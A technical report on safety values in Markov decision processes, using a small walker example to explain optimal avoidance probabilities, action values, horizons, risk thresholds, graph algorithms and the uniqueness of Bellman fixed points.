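# The maximum probability of avoiding bad states in a Markov decision process

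## Markov decision processes and the safety value

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts repeatedly in a world where the results of its actions are partly random. At each step the agent is in some state and picks one of the actions available there. The probabilities of each possible next state depend only on the current state and the action. The model grew out of operations research in the 1950s and is now used in economics, robotics, communication protocol design and machine learning.

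Most work on MDPs concerns an agent that tries to collect as much reward as it can. In the safety problem, some states are bad (a robot at the bottom of a hole, a gambler with no money left), and the agent tries to avoid them forever. The task is to find the safety value of each state, which is the highest probability with which an agent starting there can do so.

A well-known toy example is Frozen Lake, in which a robot must cross a slippery grid to reach a gem without falling into holes. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) describes a lake where a robot that tries to go right does so with probability 0.8 and slides up or down with probability 0.1 each. On one grid, the shortest route to the gem takes 10 moves, but the robot has a better chance of arriving if it never tries to go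 right at one cell beside a hole. Instead, it keeps stepping up and coming back until it happens to slide past. The quickest of the strategies that maximise the chance of arriving takes about 34 moves on average. Careful behaviour in an MDP can look inefficient, which is one reason to compute it instead of guessing.

### States, actions and policies

A finite MDP consists of a finite set of states, a finite, non-empty set of actions for each state, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) for every state s, action a available in s, and next state s′. For each s and a, these probabilities add up to 1.

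A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In general, it maps the history of states and actions so far to a probability distribution over the actions available now. A policy is deterministic if it chooses a single action with certainty after each history, and memoryless if its choice depends only on the current state. Other authors call a policy a "strategy" or "scheduler". Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues prefer "adversary" in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*. The term suits verification, where the choices often represent an unknown environment and the analyst wants to know the worst it could do.

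Once a policy is fixed, the probability of a finite history is the product, over all its steps, of the probability that the policy chooses the action taken and the probability that this action leads to the next state. Standard measure theory extends these probabilities to sets of infinite histories. The set of histories that never reach a bad state is measurable because its complement is a countable union of events that are each determined by finitely many steps.

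### The running example

The rest of this report uses one small MDP as an example. It has four states, A, B, G and X. G is safe, X is bad, and an agent that enters either stays there. The agent's choice of action matters only in A and B.

| State | Action | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A | cross | G with probability 0.8, X with probability 0.2 |
| A | climb | stays at A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.45, X with probability 0.05 |
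| B | descend | G with probability 0.95, X with probability 0.05 |
| B | return | A with certainty |

Suppose a walker at A wants to reach the valley G. She can cross a dangerous slope directly or climb to a ridge B, from which the descent is easier. Each attempt to climb has a probability of 0.5 of leaving her at A and a small probability of a fall. The history in which her first attempt leaves her at A, her second reaches B, and she then descends safely has probability 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.95, or about 0.214.

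### The safety value

Bad states are absorbing by convention, meaning the agent never leaves them. This does not change the maximum probability of avoiding bad states, because a run that visits one has already failed.

Write Safe(s, π) for the probability that an agent that starts in s and follows policy π never visits a bad state. The safety value of s is the best that any policy can do:

V*(s) = max over all policies π of Safe(s, π)

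The minimal risk of s is 1 − V*(s), the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching a bad state from there.

The maximum is taken over all policies, including those that randomise or use their entire history. In a finite MDP, however, a single memoryless, deterministic policy attains V*(s) from every state s, so the agent can use the same table, with one action per state, wherever it starts. Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues (2019), in *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes*, trace this result to work by Ronald Howard in 1960 and David Blackwell in 1962.

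It matters that the set of actions is finite, as well as the set of states. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* with one ordinary state, one bad state and an infinite list of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, .... Action aᵢ leads to the bad state with probability 1/2^(i+1) and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. An agent that starts with action aₖ and moves one place down the list at every step has a total risk of at most 1/2^k, so it can bring its safety as close to 1 as it likes by starting far enough down the list. A memoryless agent has to use the same action (or the same random mixture of actions) at every step, so it runs the same positive risk each time and reaches the bad state with probability 1. No policy attains safety exactly 1, because the first action carries some risk, so the "max" in the definition would have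 to become a supremum. Neither problem arises with finitely many states and actions.

For the running example the theorem reduces the search to four policies, because A and B each offer two actions.

| Choice at A | Choice at B | Safety from A | Safety from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cross | descend | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| cross | return | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| climb | descend | 0.855 | 0.95 |
| climb | return | 0 | 0 |

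In the third row, the walker keeps climbing and eventually leaves A. Each attempt takes her to B with probability 0.45 and to X with probability 0.05, so she leaves A with probability 0.5 per attempt and eventually reaches the ridge with probability 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. From there she gets down with probability 0.95, so her overall probability of getting down is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. In the fourth row, she goes up and comes back for ever, so she never reaches G. Each climb carries a 5% chance of a fall, so she eventually falls with probability 1.

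So the policy "climb, then descend" attains the optimal values V*(A) = 0.855, V*(B) = 0.95, V*(G) = 1 and V*(X) = 0. The minimal risks are 0.145 at A and 0.05 at B. Listing every policy takes too long for much larger models, since a model with thirty states and two actions in each has more than a billion deterministic memoryless policies. Practical methods compute V* without listing them.

### Action values and safety loss

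Climbing belongs both to the best policy in the table and to the worst. To judge a single action one has to fix what comes after it, and the natural choice is to suppose that the agent does as well as possible from the next step on. The action value does this by averaging V* over the states that the action may lead to:

Q*(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V*(s′), summed over all next states s′

For the four actions of the example this gives:

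- Q*(A, cross) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8
- Q*(A, climb) = 0.5 × 0.855 + 0.45 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.4275 + 0.4275 = 0.855
- Q*(B, descend) = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95
- Q*(B, return) = 1 × 0.855 = 0.855

The calculation is also a check on the values. The better action at A has value 0.855, which equals V*(A), and the better action at B has value 0.95, which equals V*(B). These values must match because the best an agent can do from a state is to take the best action first and act optimally afterwards.

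No action value can exceed the safety value of its state. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues show this by contradiction. If Q*(s, a) were larger than V*(s), an agent could take a first and then follow the best policy from wherever it landed. It would be safe with probability Q*(s, a), which is more than the supposed maximum. The difference

V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

is therefore never negative. It is the safety loss of the action: the amount of achievable safety that the agent gives up by taking a in s. Crossing has a loss of 0.055 and returning a loss of 0.095, while climbing and descending lose nothing. An action with zero loss is value-preserving. Other texts call such an action locally optimal, conserving or safe. Every state has at least one, and in a finite MDP an agent that takes only such actions attains the safety value.

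An action's safety loss is different from its immediate danger. Returning from B to A carries no immediate risk, but it has the largest loss of the four because it puts the walker back below a climb she had already survived. Climbing has a 0.05 probability of killing her immediately, but its loss is zero because no action available at A is safer, and V*(A) already accounts for that risk.

### Safety and reachability

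Much of the literature never mentions maximal safety and speaks of minimal reachability instead. The two problems are the same. Under any given policy, every infinite history either visits a bad state at some point or never does, so

Safe(s, π) = 1 − (probability of reaching a bad state from s under π)

A policy that maximizes the probability of avoiding bad states also minimizes the probability of reaching one, so V*(s) is 1 minus the smallest achievable probability of reaching a bad state. Haddad and Monmege (2016) derive this in one line in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* and consider only reachability after that.

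We can also use risks throughout the example. The risk of crossing is 0.2, and the risk of climbing is 0.5 × 0.145 + 0.45 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145. The minimal risk of A is the smaller of the two. Papers differ on whether "value" means the minimal risk or the maximum probability of safety. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues define the "value" of a safety problem as the minimal risk, so in their terms the value of A is 0.145.

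The maximum probability of avoiding bad states can differ from the maximum probability of reaching a good state. Suppose that B had a third action, "wait", which kept the walker on the ridge with certainty. She could then stay there forever, so V*(B) would rise to 1 and V*(A) to 0.9. Her maximum probability of reaching G would still be 0.95 from B and 0.855 from A. In the original example, the two probabilities are equal only because G is the one place where she can stay out of X indefinitely.

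### Where the problem came from

In the 1950s, Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, which relates the value of a state to the values of its successors. At about the same time, mathematicians began to ask how a gambler should bet to reach a fixed fortune before going broke. In *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, Breiman credits Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage as the first to set out and solve such problems systematically, in work they began in 1956. They published their book *How to Gamble If You Must* in 1965. Maitra and Sudderth, who later wrote their own book on the subject, describe Dubins and Savage's book as a general theory of control under chance, written in gambling terms, in which the gambler controls the random course of her fortune by choosing which games to play and how much to stake.

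Its best-known result is that a gambler with a fraction f of the fortune she wants should play boldly when the odds are against her. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* recounts that her optimal stake is the smaller of f and 1 − f, so she bets either everything she has or exactly what she still needs. Breiman gives a recursion for a coin-tossing game with a limited number of plays. Let φₙ(f) be the best chance of reaching the goal with n plays left, and let p be the probability of winning a toss. Then φₙ(f) is the maximum, over all permitted stakes z, of the action value p · φₙ₋₁(f + z) + (1 − p) · φₙ₋₁(f − z).

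*Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) extends the gambling approach to very general state spaces and shows that a deterministic memoryless policy still maximises the chance of hitting a target before a dangerous set. Solvency games have no target. The gambler tries only to avoid ruin, which is the safety problem with an unbounded set of fortunes as its states. *On Periodic and Aperiodic Optimal Strategies in Solvency Games* (2026) shows that, if some available bet has a positive expected gain, a strategy is optimal for staying solvent exactly when it maximises, from every fortune, the chance of reaching each higher fortune before ruin.

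Computer scientists came to the problem by trying to prove properties of programs and protocols that fail at random. They needed a formal language for stating those properties. Hansson and Jonsson (1994), in *A logic for reasoning about time and reliability*, supplied one for statements such as "after a request there is at least a 98% probability that the service follows within 2 seconds". Their models were Markov chains, which have random transitions but no choice of actions. Bianco and de Alfaro (1995), in *Model checking of probabilistic and nondeterministic systems*, studied systems that have both. Programs called probabilistic model checkers, among them PRISM and later Storm, automated the work. The user supplies an MDP and a formula, and the program computes the probability.

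In this logic, a formula that bounds a probability is true only if the bound holds under every policy, as Baier, de Alfaro and colleagues (2018) explain in *Model Checking Probabilistic Systems*. "From A, the agent avoids X with probability at least 0.8" is therefore false, because an agent that climbs and returns for ever is sure to end in X. The safety value shows whether at least one policy achieves the bound, and for 0.8 one does. In *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022) use "verification" for checking that every policy meets a bound and "strategy synthesis" for finding a policy that does, and the same tools handle both.

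In the late 2010s, researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, began using synthesis to build shields. An agent may try dangerous actions as it learns, so a shield sits between the agent and its environment, checks each proposed action, and replaces those it classifies as too risky.

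## Choosing the bad states, the time horizon and the acceptable risk

V*(A) = 0.855 is the maximum probability that the walker, starting from A, never falls, given unlimited time and no need to reach a destination. A different rule, deadline or goal gives a different value and often a different best action. A poor choice of rule, deadline or goal usually shows in the result. The value may be 0 or 1 in every state, or the best policy may do something absurd.

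### Bad states and bad histories

Some rules concern a stretch of time, such as "never more than two consecutive steps in the hot zone". The agent's position alone is not enough to tell whether it has broken this rule, because an agent in the hot zone may have only just arrived. The modeller therefore adds a counter to the state, which is 0 outside the zone and rises by 1 with each consecutive step inside. Every state with the counter at 3 is bad, because the agent has then broken the rule.

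Suppose A is the hot zone, split into A1 for the walker's first step there and A2 for her second in a row. If she climbs from A2 and ends up at A again, she has failed. At A2, crossing has an action value of 0.8 and climbing has 0.45 × 0.95 = 0.4275, so she should cross. At A1, climbing has an action value of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.95 = 0.8275, so she should climb. The rule lowers her safety value from 0.855 to 0.8275, and her best policy is to climb once, then cross if she ends up at A again. This policy is memoryless in the enlarged model but needs memory in the original, because its action at A depends on the visit. Marking A itself as bad would make her safety value 0 before her first step.

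*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses the general version of this construction for reinforcement learning. This version covers rules whose every violation becomes certain after finitely many steps. A history that makes a violation certain is called a bad prefix. To recognise the bad prefixes, the modeller needs a deterministic finite automaton, which is a machine with finitely many states that reads the history one step at a time. The states of the product MDP are pairs (s, q), where s is a state of the original MDP and q is a state of the automaton. Action a leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with probability P(s′ | s, a) if the automaton moves from q to q′ on reading the labels of s′, and with probability 0 otherwise. The bad states are the pairs in which the automaton has recognised a bad prefix.

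The product has at most as many states as the MDP's state count times the automaton's. Goodall and Belardinelli trained agents on the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers. One rule allowed the submarine to surface only with a diver aboard and forbade it to run out of oxygen or collide with enemies. The automaton for this rule had 5 states. Another rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, and its automaton needed 31 states to count the steps. Enforcing both rules at once could take 5 × 31 = 155 copies of the original state space.

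Many pairs never occur, so the number of states needed can be much smaller. If 100 states out of 1,000 are hot, the hot-zone rule needs 900 + 2 × 100 + 1 = 1,101 states instead of 4 × 1,000, where the 1 is a single bad state. Complicated rules can require much more computation. For rules written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about histories, Kwiatkowska and colleagues give a complexity that is polynomial in the size of the MDP but doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

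### Finite or unlimited time

Let Vₙ(s) be the highest probability of avoiding the bad states for the next n steps. V₀ is 1 in every state that is not bad and 0 in the others, and each further step adds one choice at the front:

Vₙ(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₙ₋₁(s′)

The same numbers serve later as successive approximations to V*. For the walker, the recursion gives these action values:

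| Steps left | A: cross | A: climb | B: descend | B: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.925 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.925 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8725 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Unlimited | 0.8 | 0.855 | 0.95 | 0.855 |

With one step left, returning is the safest action at B because the step carries no risk, and the danger of standing at A again lies beyond the horizon. With two steps left, the actions are equally safe, and with three or more she should descend. A finite-horizon policy is therefore a table with one row for each number of steps left. The agent needs to know the time, but nothing else about the past. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023) prove the same for a broad class of systems with continuous states in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*.

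The end of the horizon should correspond to something real, such as the arrival of a rescue team. If the walker instead plans only one step ahead each time, she climbs at A, returns at B, and repeats this loop until she falls. This is the worst of her four policies, although each step is the safest available when she looks only one step ahead.

Planning further ahead fixes this. According to the turnpike theorem, when enough steps remain, every action that is optimal for the finite horizon is also optimal for unlimited time. *Turnpikes and Random Walk* (Piunovskiy, 2021) gives a short proof for discounted rewards, which count for less the later they come. The same argument works for safety. Let Δ be the smallest positive safety loss of any action in the model. As n grows, Vₙ falls towards V*, so eventually it exceeds V* by less than Δ in every state. From then on, with n + 1 steps left, an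 action with a positive loss has a value below V*(s), so it cannot be optimal, because a value-preserving action has a value of at least V*(s). In the example, Δ is 0.055 and V₃(A) exceeds V*(A) by 0.035, so the argument covers every horizon of four steps or more.

"Enough steps" can mean a very large number, even in a small model. *Strategy complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision processes and simple stochastic games* (Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen, 2012) constructs a family of MDPs in which the agent tries to reach a target within a time limit and every random transition is a fair coin toss between two successors. In one state, the agent chooses between a coin toss that decides almost at once whether it reaches the target and a slower route that is certain to succeed eventually but requires i tails in a row. The slow route is the better choice only when more than 2^(i−2) steps remain.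 With i = 22, the model has 48 states, and the slow route is better only when more than a million steps remain.

There may be no quick way to find the right action for a long horizon either. In *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018) prove that deciding whether a given action is the best first move is EXPTIME-complete when the horizon is written in binary, which places it among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. A horizon of a million takes only 20 binary digits to write, but the recursion needs a million rounds. The result holds both for collecting rewards and for reaching a target in time.

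The turnpike theorem does not help to choose between actions that tie over unlimited time. Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen give an MDP in which the best action at one state depends on the remainder when the number of steps left is divided by a prime. By combining copies for different primes, they get MDPs in which the optimal policy never becomes constant and repeats with a period that grows faster than exponentially in the square root of the number of states. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues note more generally that there may be no single policy that is best on every finite horizon.

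### When every state leaks

Suppose that rocks sometimes fall in the valley G and kill the walker with probability 0.0001 per step. No state is now free of risk, so V* is 0 everywhere. Every action, including the return from B to A, has a safety loss of zero, and the safety value no longer distinguishes good policies from bad ones. V* would also be 0 if the risk in the valley were 0.01 per step, although the chance of surviving 10,000 steps there would fall from about 0.37 to about 2 in 10^44.

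In a finite MDP, V*(s) is positive exactly when some policy can reach a certainly safe state from s with positive probability and without visiting a bad state first. If such a policy exists, the agent can follow it to the certainly safe state and then stay safe forever. Conversely, suppose no such policy exists, and let N be the number of states. Then every policy has a positive probability of reaching a bad state within N steps. There are only finitely many deterministic plans of that length, so this probability has a minimum p > 0. The probability of surviving kN steps is therefore at most (1 − p)^k, which tends to 0 as k grows, so V*(s) = 0.

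Control theorists have found the same divide in systems with continuous states. Laurenti and Lahijanian observe that the safety probability over unlimited time equals the probability of safely reaching a region that the system never leaves, or 0 if there is no such region. A survey, *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021), states that this probability is zero everywhere in a compact safe set exactly when the set contains no absorbing set. When a controller chooses the actions, the probability can be above zero if some choice of actions keeps the process inside a smaller set, which *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) calls weakly absorbing. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, turn the condition into a method for systems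 without control. They compute a set that no disturbance can push the system out of, then use sampled disturbances to bound the probability of safely reaching it within a finite time.

Wu and colleagues assume that disturbances have a known maximum size. Many models instead use Gaussian noise, which has no maximum. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, give the example of a system whose next position is the control input plus standard Gaussian noise, and which must stay strictly between −1 and 1. The best input is always 0, and even then the system fails with a probability of at least 30% per step. Widening the limits to −5 and 5 cuts the failure probability to about 6 in 10 million per step, but V* remains 0. If the modeller then discards all noise beyond four standard deviations, V* becomes 1. Neither value describes the system well, since the difference between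 them depends on how the model treats extremely rare noise.

The usual remedy is a fixed horizon. Because the noise is Gaussian, Cosner and colleagues bound the probability of leaving the safe set within K steps, and *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) does the same for the same reason. In the valley with a risk of 0.0001, the walker has a probability of about 0.77 of surviving 1,000 steps if she climbs and then descends, and about 0.72 if she crosses. If she climbs and returns forever, she has almost no chance of surviving.

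Using the failure rate per step avoids the choice of a horizon. For a memoryless policy, this rate is 1 − ρ, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities between the states that are not bad and that the agent can reach. In the long run, the survival probability shrinks by a factor of ρ per step. The failure rate is about 0.034 for climbing and returning, and 0.0001 for any policy that ends in the valley. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues show that when the transition probabilities are generic (drawn at random, with every transition possible), one deterministic memoryless policy eventually has a higher survival probability than any other memoryless policy, from every starting state. Memory does not always help. *On the link between infinite horizon control and quasi-stationary distributions* (2016) proves that, for a class of controlled populations, no policy that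 uses the past has a lower extinction rate than the best memoryless policy. *A variational formula for risk-sensitive reward* (2015) treats finding the slowest exit from a set as a case of maximising the growth rate of a reward that multiplies from step to step.

The failure rate doesn't count what happens before the agent settles into its long-run behaviour. Crossing and climbing both have a rate of 0.0001 because both lead to the valley, even though the walker is more likely to reach it if she climbs. A fixed horizon is better when the early risks are large and the task has a natural length.

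### Avoiding danger or reaching a goal

With the "wait" action from the previous section, the walker's safest policy at B is to stay on the ridge for ever. A delivery robot that never leaves its charging station may also be perfectly safe, but it delivers nothing. A value of 1 at the start is therefore a reason to check what the safest policy does.

Under a reach-avoid objective, the agent maximises the probability of reaching a goal state without visiting a bad state first. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the example of a robot on a small grid, and write its objective as the maximum probability of "not hazard until goal". The recursion is the same as before, with the value fixed at 1 in the goal and 0 in the bad states, and an agent that never reaches the goal scores 0. Avoidance over unlimited time is a reach-avoid problem in which every certainly safe state counts as a goal. Specifying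 a separate goal lets the modeller exclude the ridge and the charging station from the goal states.

For pure avoidance, a policy can be checked one action at a time, because an agent that takes only value-preserving actions attains the safety value. This check is not enough for reach-avoid. Her best chance of reaching G from B is 0.95, and it is still 0.95 if she waits one step, so waiting preserves the value. But if she waits at every step, she never reaches G.

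A deadline removes this difficulty. No finite history violates "reach the valley eventually", since she might still get there, but any 30-step history that misses the valley is a bad prefix for "reach the valley within 30 steps". Adding a step counter to the state turns the deadline into a bad state to avoid, as in the Seaquest rule about surfacing. Conversely, *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* recovers the recursion for staying safe for N steps as a special case of its recursion for reaching a target.

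Pure avoidance still suits a shield, because the agent behind it has a reward of its own to pursue.

### The acceptable risk

The risk threshold λ is the largest acceptable probability of ever reaching a bad state from the start. No policy can meet a threshold below the minimal risk, which is 0.145 from A. A threshold of 0.15 can be met but excludes the policy of crossing at once, which a threshold of 0.2 allows. Choosing among the remaining policies, for instance by their reward, is a separate problem.

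A risk threshold for one episode (a single run of the task) should depend on how many episodes there will be. If each episode fails independently with probability r, the probability of at least one failure in m episodes is 1 − (1 − r)^m. A risk of 0.001 per episode becomes about 63% over 1,000 episodes, whether one robot runs them all or 1,000 robots run one each. To keep the total risk over those 1,000 episodes at 5%, the risk per episode must be about 0.00005. A walker who sets out from A ten times has a total risk of at least 79%, whatever she does.

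A high safety probability per episode can still leave a large chance of a violation over many episodes. Goodall and Belardinelli compared two shielding methods on four tasks that required safety probabilities of 0.95 to 0.99 per episode. A method that only just met the 0.99 threshold would have a 63% chance of a violation within 100 episodes. Their own method had a measured safety probability of 0.997 on both tasks with that threshold, which still gives about a 26% chance of a violation over 100 episodes.

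The same arithmetic applies within an episode. To keep the total risk below λ, Goodall and Belardinelli give each step a risk allowance, and the allowances add up to at most λ. Over T steps, each allowance can be λ/T, which they consider typically too cautious. Over unlimited time, the allowances have to shrink. One series they suggest gives 61% of the total to the first step and about 0.006% to the hundredth, so a long-running agent is soon allowed almost no risk per step.

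The 63% figure assumes that failures are independent. If they all had one cause, such as a design fault that either every robot has or none has, the probability of at least one failure in 1,000 episodes could be as low as 0.001. But then one failure would probably come with hundreds of others. A designer worried about that outcome has to limit the number of simultaneous failures as well as the probability of any failure.

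## Finding the certainly safe states and setting up the equation

A state is certainly safe if an agent starting there can avoid the bad states with probability 1. In the running example, only the valley G is certainly safe. States that are neither bad nor certainly safe are undecided. Finding the certainly safe states takes no arithmetic. We have to find them first because the equation for V* usually has many solutions until we fix the values of these states at 1.

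### The graph algorithm

The algorithm grows a set R of states from which no policy can rule out a visit to a bad state. Forejt and colleagues give it in terms of minimal reachability. In terms of safety, it runs as follows:

1. Start with R equal to the set of bad states.
2. Add to R every state in which each available action has a positive probability of leading into R.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing. The states outside R are certainly safe.

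In the running example, R starts as {X}. The first round adds A, because both crossing and climbing can lead from A to X. It does not add B, because returning from B leads only to A, which is outside R when the round begins. In the second round, both actions at B can lead into R, so B is added. The third round adds nothing, since G is the only state left outside R and an agent in G stays there.

Every state outside R has an action whose possible results all lie outside R, since otherwise step 2 would have added it. An agent that always takes such an action is certain never to reach a bad state. From a state added in round k, every action has a positive probability of leading to a bad state or to one added earlier, so whatever the agent does, it has a positive probability of reaching a bad state within k steps. That probability is at least η^k, where η is the smallest positive transition probability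 in the model. Here η is 0.05, so the minimal risk is at least 0.05 at A and 0.0025 at B. The actual values are 0.145 and 0.05.

Step 2 depends only on whether a probability is positive, so the result would be the same whether crossing killed the walker nine times in ten or once in a billion. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, call such algorithms graph-based, because they need only the graph of possible transitions. Rounding errors cannot affect the result, and according to Forejt and colleagues, settling some states this way also reduces rounding errors in the later numerical work.

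The result can change when a probability becomes exactly 0 or stops being 0. If the descent from B carried no risk, B would be certainly safe. If rocks could fall in the valley, however rarely, G would join R in the first round and no state would be left outside. To find the certainly safe states, the modeller therefore needs to know which transitions are possible, but not their exact probabilities.

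Every round except the last adds at least one state, so there are at most as many rounds as states. A simple program that rescans the model in every round takes time proportional to the number of states times the number of transitions. A faster program keeps a count for each state of the actions that cannot yet lead into R. When a state joins R, the program checks every transition into that state. If the transition belongs to an unmarked action, the program marks the action and subtracts 1 from the count of the state where the action is available. A state joins R when its count reaches 0. This program handles each transition once, so its running time is linear in the size of the model. A grid with a million cells, four actions per cell and three possible results per action has 12 million transitions, which an ordinary computer can process in seconds.

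Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, express the same calculation as a distance r. It is 0 in the bad states, and elsewhere

r(s) = 1 + max over actions a of (min of r(s′) over the states s′ that a may lead to)

A state's distance is the number of steps to a bad state if the agent delays as long as it can and every random outcome is the worst one for it. The distance is 0 at X, 1 at A, 2 at B and infinite at G. It is infinite exactly in the certainly safe states.

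### An equation with many solutions

In every state that is not bad, V* equals the largest action value, so it satisfies the optimality equation:

- v(s) = 0 if s is bad
- v(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) otherwise

The right-hand side defines the Bellman operator T, which turns a vector v, with one number per state, into an updated vector Tv. A solution of the equation is a vector with Tv = v, which mathematicians call a fixed point of T. For the running example, the equation becomes:

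- v(X) = 0
- v(G) = v(G)
- v(A) = max{0.8 · v(G), 0.5 · v(A) + 0.45 · v(B)}
- v(B) = max{0.95 · v(G), v(A)}

Any value of v(G) satisfies the equation for G, so the equations have more than one solution. Setting v(G) = 1 gives V*, setting v(G) = 0 gives all zeros, and setting v(G) = 0.5 gives 0.4275 at A and 0.475 at B. The distance r does not have this problem, because its equation at G is r(G) = 1 + r(G), which only infinity satisfies.

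The same thing happens in every MDP with a certainly safe state. Multiplying V* by any number between 0 and 1 scales both sides of the equation equally, so the result is another solution. The equation can have a single solution only if V* is 0 everywhere. *Characterization and Computation of Infinite Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes*, by Tkachev and Abate, describes the same difficulty for processes without actions. The zero function always solves their safety equation, and the true safety probability is the largest solution that does not exceed 1.

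V* is the greatest solution with actions too, so no other solution with values between 0 and 1 exceeds it in any state. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a greatest solution exists because T is monotone, meaning that raising some entries of v never lowers any entry of Tv. The theorem also gives the greatest solution as the supremum of all vectors v with v ≤ Tv in every state, so any such vector is a lower bound on V* and can serve as a certificate.

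The greatest solution is V*. Let V₀ be the vector from the finite-horizon recursion, which is 1 in every state that is not bad. Any solution v with values between 0 and 1 satisfies v ≤ V₀. Applying T to both sides leaves v unchanged and turns V₀ into V₁, so v ≤ V₁. Repeating this step gives v ≤ Vₙ for every n, and since Vₙ decreases to V* as n grows, v ≤ V*. Iterating from the all-zero vector instead would stay at zero, because T maps that vector to itself.

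*Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games* (Phalakarn and Hasuo, 2026) shows that the optimal safety probability is the greatest fixed point of the Bellman operator when the bad states have value 0, while the optimal reachability probability is the least fixed point when the target states have value 1. An agent enters a bad state or reaches a target at a definite step, so it makes sense to compute safety by starting at 1 and subtracting the chance of failure by each step, and reachability by starting at 0 and adding the chance of success. The paper is mainly about a family of two-player games in which the winner depends on which states recur forever. The value of such a game is still a fixed point of the Bellman operator, but in general it is neither the least nor the greatest.

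### End components and the unique solution

Once we fix v at 1 in the certainly safe states and at 0 in the bad states, V* is the only solution. In the example, v(G) = 1 leaves two equations:

- v(A) = max{0.8, 0.5 · v(A) + 0.45 · v(B)}
- v(B) = max{0.95, v(A)}

Suppose v(A) were larger than 0.95. Then v(B) would equal v(A), and the first equation would make v(A) the larger of 0.8 and 0.95 · v(A), which is impossible. So v(B) = 0.95. The first equation then becomes v(A) = max{0.8, 0.5 · v(A) + 0.4275}, and its only solution is 0.855.

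The general argument uses end components. An end component is a set of states, with at least one action chosen in each, such that the chosen actions never lead outside the set and an agent using them can get from any state in the set to any other. In the running example, {G} and {X} are end components. {A, B} is not, even though the walker can climb and return, because climbing can also lead to X. If climbing carried no risk of a fall, {A, B} would be an end component, and she could safely walk up and down forever.

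An agent can stay inside an end component forever, so every state in an end component without bad states is certainly safe. No end component can therefore consist only of undecided states. Under any policy, the states and actions that an agent uses infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. So an agent that starts in an undecided state reaches a bad or certainly safe state with probability 1, whatever its policy.

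It follows that the solution is unique. Let u and v be two solutions with the fixed values, and suppose that in every undecided state an agent takes an action that attains the maximum for u. Then u(s) equals the average of u over the next states, while v(s) is at least the average of v over them, so u(s) − v(s) is at most the average difference one step later. The difference is 0 once the agent reaches a bad or certainly safe state, and it is never more than 1. Applying this bound n times therefore shows that u(s) − v(s) is at most the probability that the agent is still in an undecided state after n steps. This probability tends to 0 as n grows, so u ≤ v. The same argument with u and v exchanged gives v ≤ u, so u = v.

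Haddad and Monmege prove the result after merging only the end components into a single safe state. Some certainly safe states lie outside every end component, such as a platform whose only exit leads directly to G. The equation already gives these states the value 1, so merging them too is optional.

An optional second graph search finds the undecided states with V* = 0, which leaves fewer values to compute. It starts from the certainly safe states and repeatedly adds every undecided state in which at least one action has a positive probability of leading into the set built so far. The undecided states it never adds have V* = 0, because every policy fails from them with probability 1. In the running example, the search adds both A and B in the first round, because crossing and descending can lead to G.

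In *Regularization of Bellman equations for infinite-horizon probabilistic properties*, Tkachev and Abate restore uniqueness in the same way for processes with continuous states and no actions. They fix the value at 1 on the largest part of the safe set that the process never leaves. To find it, they start with the whole safe set and repeatedly remove the points from which the process can leave what remains. In their example, the safe set consists of three intervals, and only one is left after two rounds. In a continuous space the removal may never finish, so they also cover the case where the set is known only to lie between an inner and an outer estimate. Under their assumptions, the error in the safety probability is at most a constant times the size of the gap between them.

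### How long an agent can remain undecided

Haddad and Monmege also bound the time this takes by sorting the states into layers. Layer 0 contains the bad states and the certainly safe states. Each further layer contains every remaining state in which each action has a positive probability of leading to a lower layer. Every undecided state ends up in some layer, because any states left over would each have an action that is certain to keep the agent among them, so they would contain an end component.

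Let I be the number of the last layer, and let η again be the smallest positive transition probability. From any undecided state, under any policy, the agent reaches layer 0 within I steps with probability at least η^I, because each step leads to a lower layer with probability at least η. An agent that is still undecided after I steps faces at least the same odds again, which gives

probability of remaining undecided for nI steps ≤ (1 − η^I)^n

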